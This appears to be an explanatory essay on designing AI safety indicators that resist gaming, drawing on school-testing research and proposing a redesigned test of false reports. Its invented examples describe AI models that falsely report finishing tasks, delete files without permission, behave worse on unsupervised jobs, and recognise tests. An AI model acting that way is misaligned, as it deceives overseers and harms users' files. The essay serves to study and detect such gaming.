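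The Future of Life Institute carried over 35 of the 37 indicators in its AI Safety Index from the previous edition so that readers can follow how each company's practices change. The two new indicators cover companies' responses to serious incidents and the military use of their models. Keeping the indicators stable also lets companies know almost exactly what the next edition will reward.

Neal proposes two testing systems. One would repeat questions to track pupils' achievement over time, with nothing at stake for teachers. The other would use new, unpredictable questions to judge teachers, and would rank results only within a single year. Ranking is less useful for AI safety, because the top-ranked model could still be too dangerous to release.

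Unlike schools, however, which cannot bring back last year's pupils to take this year's exam, AI testers can run last year's model on this year's questions. Suppose half of a test consists of old tasks and half of new ones, and last year's model fails 20% of the time on both halves. If its successor fails 5% of the old tasks and 15% of the new ones, about two-thirds of the gain on the old tasks does not extend to the new ones. This comparison requires developers to keep their old models available to testers, and it works best if nobody trained the old model on either half.

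### Held-out tests and how they wear out

Developers may know that a held-out test exists, as long as they do not train on it or use it to set targets. Anthropic's audits served as such a test when they showed that training Claude on test-like scenarios had not reduced misbehaviour more widely. If outsiders run the test, it can also reveal manipulation of the published score. It will reveal neglected work only if someone designs it to cover that work.

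A second test can be informative even if it is not strictly held out. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate, a safety test, under normal use. All the models tested did worse when testers tried to trick them into unsafe answers. The trick prompts are harder by design, so the drop does not show that developers had trained narrowly, but it does mean that customers should not rely on the first rating if their users may be hostile.

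Held-out tests become less reliable with repeated use because developers can choose between model versions by their test scores, even if they never train on the tests. Suppose a model misreports in 20% of runs. Its developer tries 20 small changes, none of which has any effect, and runs the held-out test 200 times after each one. Chance typically moves each result by 2.8 percentage points, so the lowest of the 20 results will average about 14.7%. The developer may honestly believe that the change with that result cut misreporting by a quarter.

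The simplest protection is to use a held-out test once, on the final model, and then replace it. Testers can also limit what developers learn from it, for instance by reporting only whether they passed. Reusing a test does not always make it much less reliable. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built a new version of an image-recognition test that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, but the models that had done best on the old test generally did best on the new one. Recht and his colleagues attributed the drop mostly to slightly harder images. Developers might tune their models more closely to a safety test if their sales depended on the results.

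### Tests that monitor themselves

*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) proposes adding audit questions to an ordinary exam that avoid its predictable patterns. *Content* audit questions cover important material that the exam usually omits. *Style* audit questions cover the usual material in an unusual form, such as a graph that slopes down when past exams have always used graphs that slope up. If pupils improve on the ordinary questions but not on the audit questions, their scores are probably inflated.

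Pupils take both parts on the same day and have the same reason to try hard, which they may not have on a separate test that does not count.

Designers face a tradeoff in deciding when to introduce audit questions. If they include them from the first year, they can measure later inflation directly, but they do not yet know which patterns teachers will exploit. If they wait, they can study the coaching books first, but they cannot easily tell how much inflation has already occurred. They can still compare schools, since the gap between ordinary and audit questions should be widest where coaching is heaviest. A 1998 study in Kentucky made a rough version of this comparison using new and reused questions. In three of four mathematics comparisons, schools with large gains did somewhat worse on the new questions relative to the old, but the study found no such pattern in reading.

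The first proper trials used mathematics tests in three grades where earlier research had documented score inflation. New York State's education department let the researchers try out new test designs. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) report in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* that the audit questions often worked as expected, even though the conditions made inflation hard to detect. This is encouraging evidence that the method can find inflation, but it isn't evidence that the method discourages teachers from coaching.

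Koretz and Béguin consider a completely unpredictable exam impractical, because it would need too many new questions and its scores would be hard to compare across years. They also see a political obstacle, because everyone in the school system benefits from rising scores, and audit questions can only leave the gains unchanged or make them look smaller. They conclude that officials would have to change their policies or bring in a third party with no stake in the results. AI developers that report their own safety scores have a similar conflict of interest.

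### Repeated tests and extra indicators

Repeating a test reduces the luck in a winning score. If the team with 20 versions of a model tested each one on four independent sets of prompts and averaged the results, the typical error would halve, and the winner's score would overstate its safety by about 0.42 instead of 1.32. Running the same prompts four times would help much less if the error came from the choice of prompts. Retesting only the winner on fresh prompts would take fewer tests. The new score would no longer be inflated by selection, though the retest would not find a safer model.

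Adding different indicators can also reduce noise, provided their errors are independent. If *k* indicators each have an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average is

σ²(1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)ρ)

Averaging five indicators with independent errors reduces the error variance to 20% of that of a single indicator. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more indicators cannot bring it below 50%. Five safety tests that all ask a model about fictional office emergencies may have strongly correlated errors, because a model that recognises one as a test will probably recognise the others.

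Adding indicators helps more with neglected work than with cheating. Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, then science, art and physical education count for nothing, so even a crude measure of these subjects can reduce the pressure to drop them. But more tests will not stop pupils who can cheat on all of them, and extra testing takes time from teaching. For developer B, even a rough count of deleted files would have been more useful than a second, very precise test of false reports.

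### Softer incentives

In the multitask model, rewards for raising a measure should be weaker when it omits much of what matters, and weaker rewards also leave less to gain from manipulation. Manheim suggests rewarding people for reaching a set standard, so that they have no reason to push the measure as high as possible. Salespeople who get a bonus for reaching a target, for example, have less reason to harass customers than those who earn more with every sale.

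When regulators set a standard, performance tends to gather around the limit, and some organisations that were doing better let their results slip. Safety limits can also turn into targets. Manheim cites the argument that limits on airline crews' working hours encouraged airlines to schedule crews close to the maximum. Raising the standard after every good result can discourage improvement. Bevan and Hood quote a remark about Soviet factories that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". A developer that expects regulators to tighten a limit whenever it does well has a similar reason to hold some improvements back.

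Sometimes it is best to attach no incentive to a measure. Manheim recommends using some measures only for feedback, for instance to find strong performers who could mentor weaker ones. But people may attach incentives to such a measure later. Britain developed a phonics check to identify children at risk of struggling with reading, and then began using it to judge schools and teachers.

Softer incentives may also reduce surrogation, since people whose pay depends on one number have more reason to equate it with success. Choi, Hecht and Tayler found less surrogation when they paid participants on several measures or let them help choose the strategy. A developer could similarly ask its safety researchers to help choose its tests and to explain each year what the scores leave out. These discussions might also reveal neglected work. Involving researchers in this way does not help against manipulation,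 because a dishonest team could use its influence to choose easy tests. Manheim also recommends setting dates to review a measure, since measures that work at first tend to fail over time. In New Zealand's hospitals, for example, gaming intensified after the early gains.

### Why rewarding improvement requires causal knowledge

These remedies would be easier to choose between if designers could calculate in advance which rules would make developers improve. But Miller and colleagues prove that any general method for finding such rules would also have to identify what causes what.

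Their theorem concerns causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The *skeleton* of a graph shows which variables are directly connected but not which way the arrows point. Suppose a procedure took data and the costs of changing each variable, then returned a rule that rewards improvement if one existed and reported failure if none did. Anyone who knew the skeleton could then find the direction of every arrow by using the procedure once per connection.

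The proof examines one connection in the causal graph at a time. Suppose developers with larger safety teams have safer models, either because larger teams make models safer or because safer models attract more safety researchers. We run the procedure to find a rule that would improve safety in an imaginary market where developers can change the size of their teams for free, but any other change costs more than it could earn. If larger teams make models safer, a rule that rewards the right amount of hiring will improve safety, so the procedure must return a rule that does so. If safer models attract researchers instead, no amount of hiring affects safety, and the procedure must report failure. Either result reveals the direction of the connection, so a graph with 12 connections takes 12 runs.

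The main assumption is that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the cause will raise the effect on average. This fails if, for example, a training method makes half of all models safer and the other half more dangerous by the same amount, because the method affects safety but cannot raise the average.

The theorem matters because observational data generally cannot determine the direction of every arrow. A regulator with years of test scores and incident reports could find many correlations and still choose a rule that encourages gaming. But Miller and colleagues state that their theorems are "not hardness results per se". Experiments can provide the missing knowledge. For example, a developer can train two copies of a model, use a safety method on only one, and compare them on a held-out test.

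A designer also doesn't need a complete causal graph to improve one indicator. The theorem is about a procedure that works for every problem of this kind, whereas the engineers who rate cars only need to know that a stronger door frame protects the passenger. A designer could also find a good rule by luck, but would need some causal evidence to know that it was good.

#### Learning by revising the rule

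Evaluators may also be able to learn from how people respond. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, imagine a university that has noticed that good school grades and the kind of car an applicant's parents drive to the visit day both predict success. If it rewards expensive cars, families will rent them, cars will stop predicting success, and the university will notice and give them less weight. If it rewards grades and pupils study harder, they will also do better at university, so grades will keep their weight.

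In one mathematical model, each person puts limited resources into whichever feature raises their score most efficiently, and the evaluator periodically refits its scoring rule to all the results so far. Under certain conditions, including a linear relationship between features and outcomes, the rule comes to reflect each feature's actual effect on outcomes.

This works only if people make real changes. Bechavod and colleagues note that deceitful changes never affect the outcome, even when the feature is important. If pupils forged their grades, the university might wrongly conclude that studying was useless. Likewise, if many developers behaved like A, a sound safety test might appear unrelated to safety. A regulator would therefore need to verify the scores before learning anything from them. It would also need to observe the outcomes. This is reasonable for deleted files, but nobody should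 wait for several catastrophes to find out which tests predict them.

### Redesigning the test of false reports

Manheim advises designers to try "pre-gaming", which means imagining how someone could raise a measure without serving its purpose. Doing this for the office-task test that A, B and C use quickly shows that a model could get a perfect score by never saying it has finished anything.

A redesigned indicator could add three checks:

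- *An outside rerun*: independent testers draw 400 office tasks at random after the developer submits its final model, and they publish every result.
- *Companion measures*: the testers record how often the model deletes files without permission, and how often it correctly reports the tasks it has finished.
- *A held-out setting*: the testers give the model 100 long unsupervised jobs that its developer has never seen.

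The table gives invented results for the three developers and for a fourth, E, whose model has become honest in every kind of work. Last year, each developer's model deleted files without permission in 5% of runs.

| Measure | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| False reports in the outside rerun | 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Files deleted without permission | 5% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
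| False reports in long unsupervised jobs | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5% |

The rerun shows the gap between A's published score and its model's behaviour. With 400 tasks, a model that misreports 20% of the time will score between about 16% and 24% in 19 tests out of 20, so A could not plausibly attribute the gap to chance. The companion measures show that B's model deletes files three times as often as before. The held-out jobs distinguish C from E. With only 100 jobs, a true rate of 20% could easily appear as 13% or 27%, but adding jobs would be expensive because each one takes so long.

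Publishing the last three rows separately shows what each developer needs to fix. It also lets a customer who never uses a model for long jobs decide that C's model is good enough. Averaging the rows into one grade would give A 15%, B about 13%, C 10% and E 5%. That order is sensible, but the average would hide this detail and give a deleted file the same weight as a false report.

Once the results are public, C will probably train its model on long jobs, as it should, so the next round of testing will need other unfamiliar settings. The testers could keep some old tasks to track progress, and run last year's models on the new tasks to check how hard those tasks are.

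### Should designers assume bad faith?

David Hume argued in 1741 that anyone designing a system of government should suppose every man to be "a knave". The case for applying this to safety indicators is that designers cannot tell honest developers from dishonest ones in advance, and that even honest developers may start gaming the indicators when they see rivals profit from it. Precautions against cheating can also catch mistakes.

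Distrust can also worsen performance. In a laboratory experiment, *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld let some participants set a minimum level of effort for others. Most of those they controlled did less than they would have done if left free, and most of these said they saw the control as a sign of distrust. Manheim cites research by Imran Rasul and others suggesting that civil servants work better with more autonomy. One of these studies, by Rasul and Daniel Rogger, covered about 4,700 public projects in Nigeria. Organisations that gave staff more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those with more incentives and monitoring completed fewer. The study was not an experiment, so the link with monitoring may exist simply because troubled organisations introduced more of it.

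This evidence concerns individuals, and an AI company under commercial pressure may respond differently. A regulator rerunning a test is unlikely to make the company's executives stop caring about safety, but its safety researchers might stop caring if they had to spend their time on paperwork for people who assumed they were lying.

A statistical check can also flag honest developers. Suppose 3 of 30 developers are deceiving the public, and the check flags 90% of deceivers and 5% of honest developers. It will flag about four developers on average, and a third of those will be honest. This does little harm if the regulator treats each flag as a reason to test again, but honest developers will have good reason to resent the check if the regulator announces each flag as a suspected fraud.

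Rules designed to withstand gaming can burden honest people. Bechavod and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such rules force even qualified people to spend effort on looking qualified. If a regulator assumes that every developer understates its failure rate by five percentage points and lowers the limit from 10% to 5%, a developer that honestly reports 7% will fail. It must then improve its model more than the original standard required, or start understating its failure rate too.

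There is therefore a strong case for assuming strategy when deciding who runs the tests and who sees the data, but a much weaker one when deciding how to treat the people involved. Checking every developer routinely singles nobody out, which may make the checks easier to accept, although the experiments above do not test this for companies. Secrecy is harder to reconcile with good faith because, although it keeps A from preparing for the test, it also keeps C from learning what went wrong if it continues after the results are in. After each round, testers could solve much of this problem by giving every developer the tasks its model failed and writing new ones for the next round.
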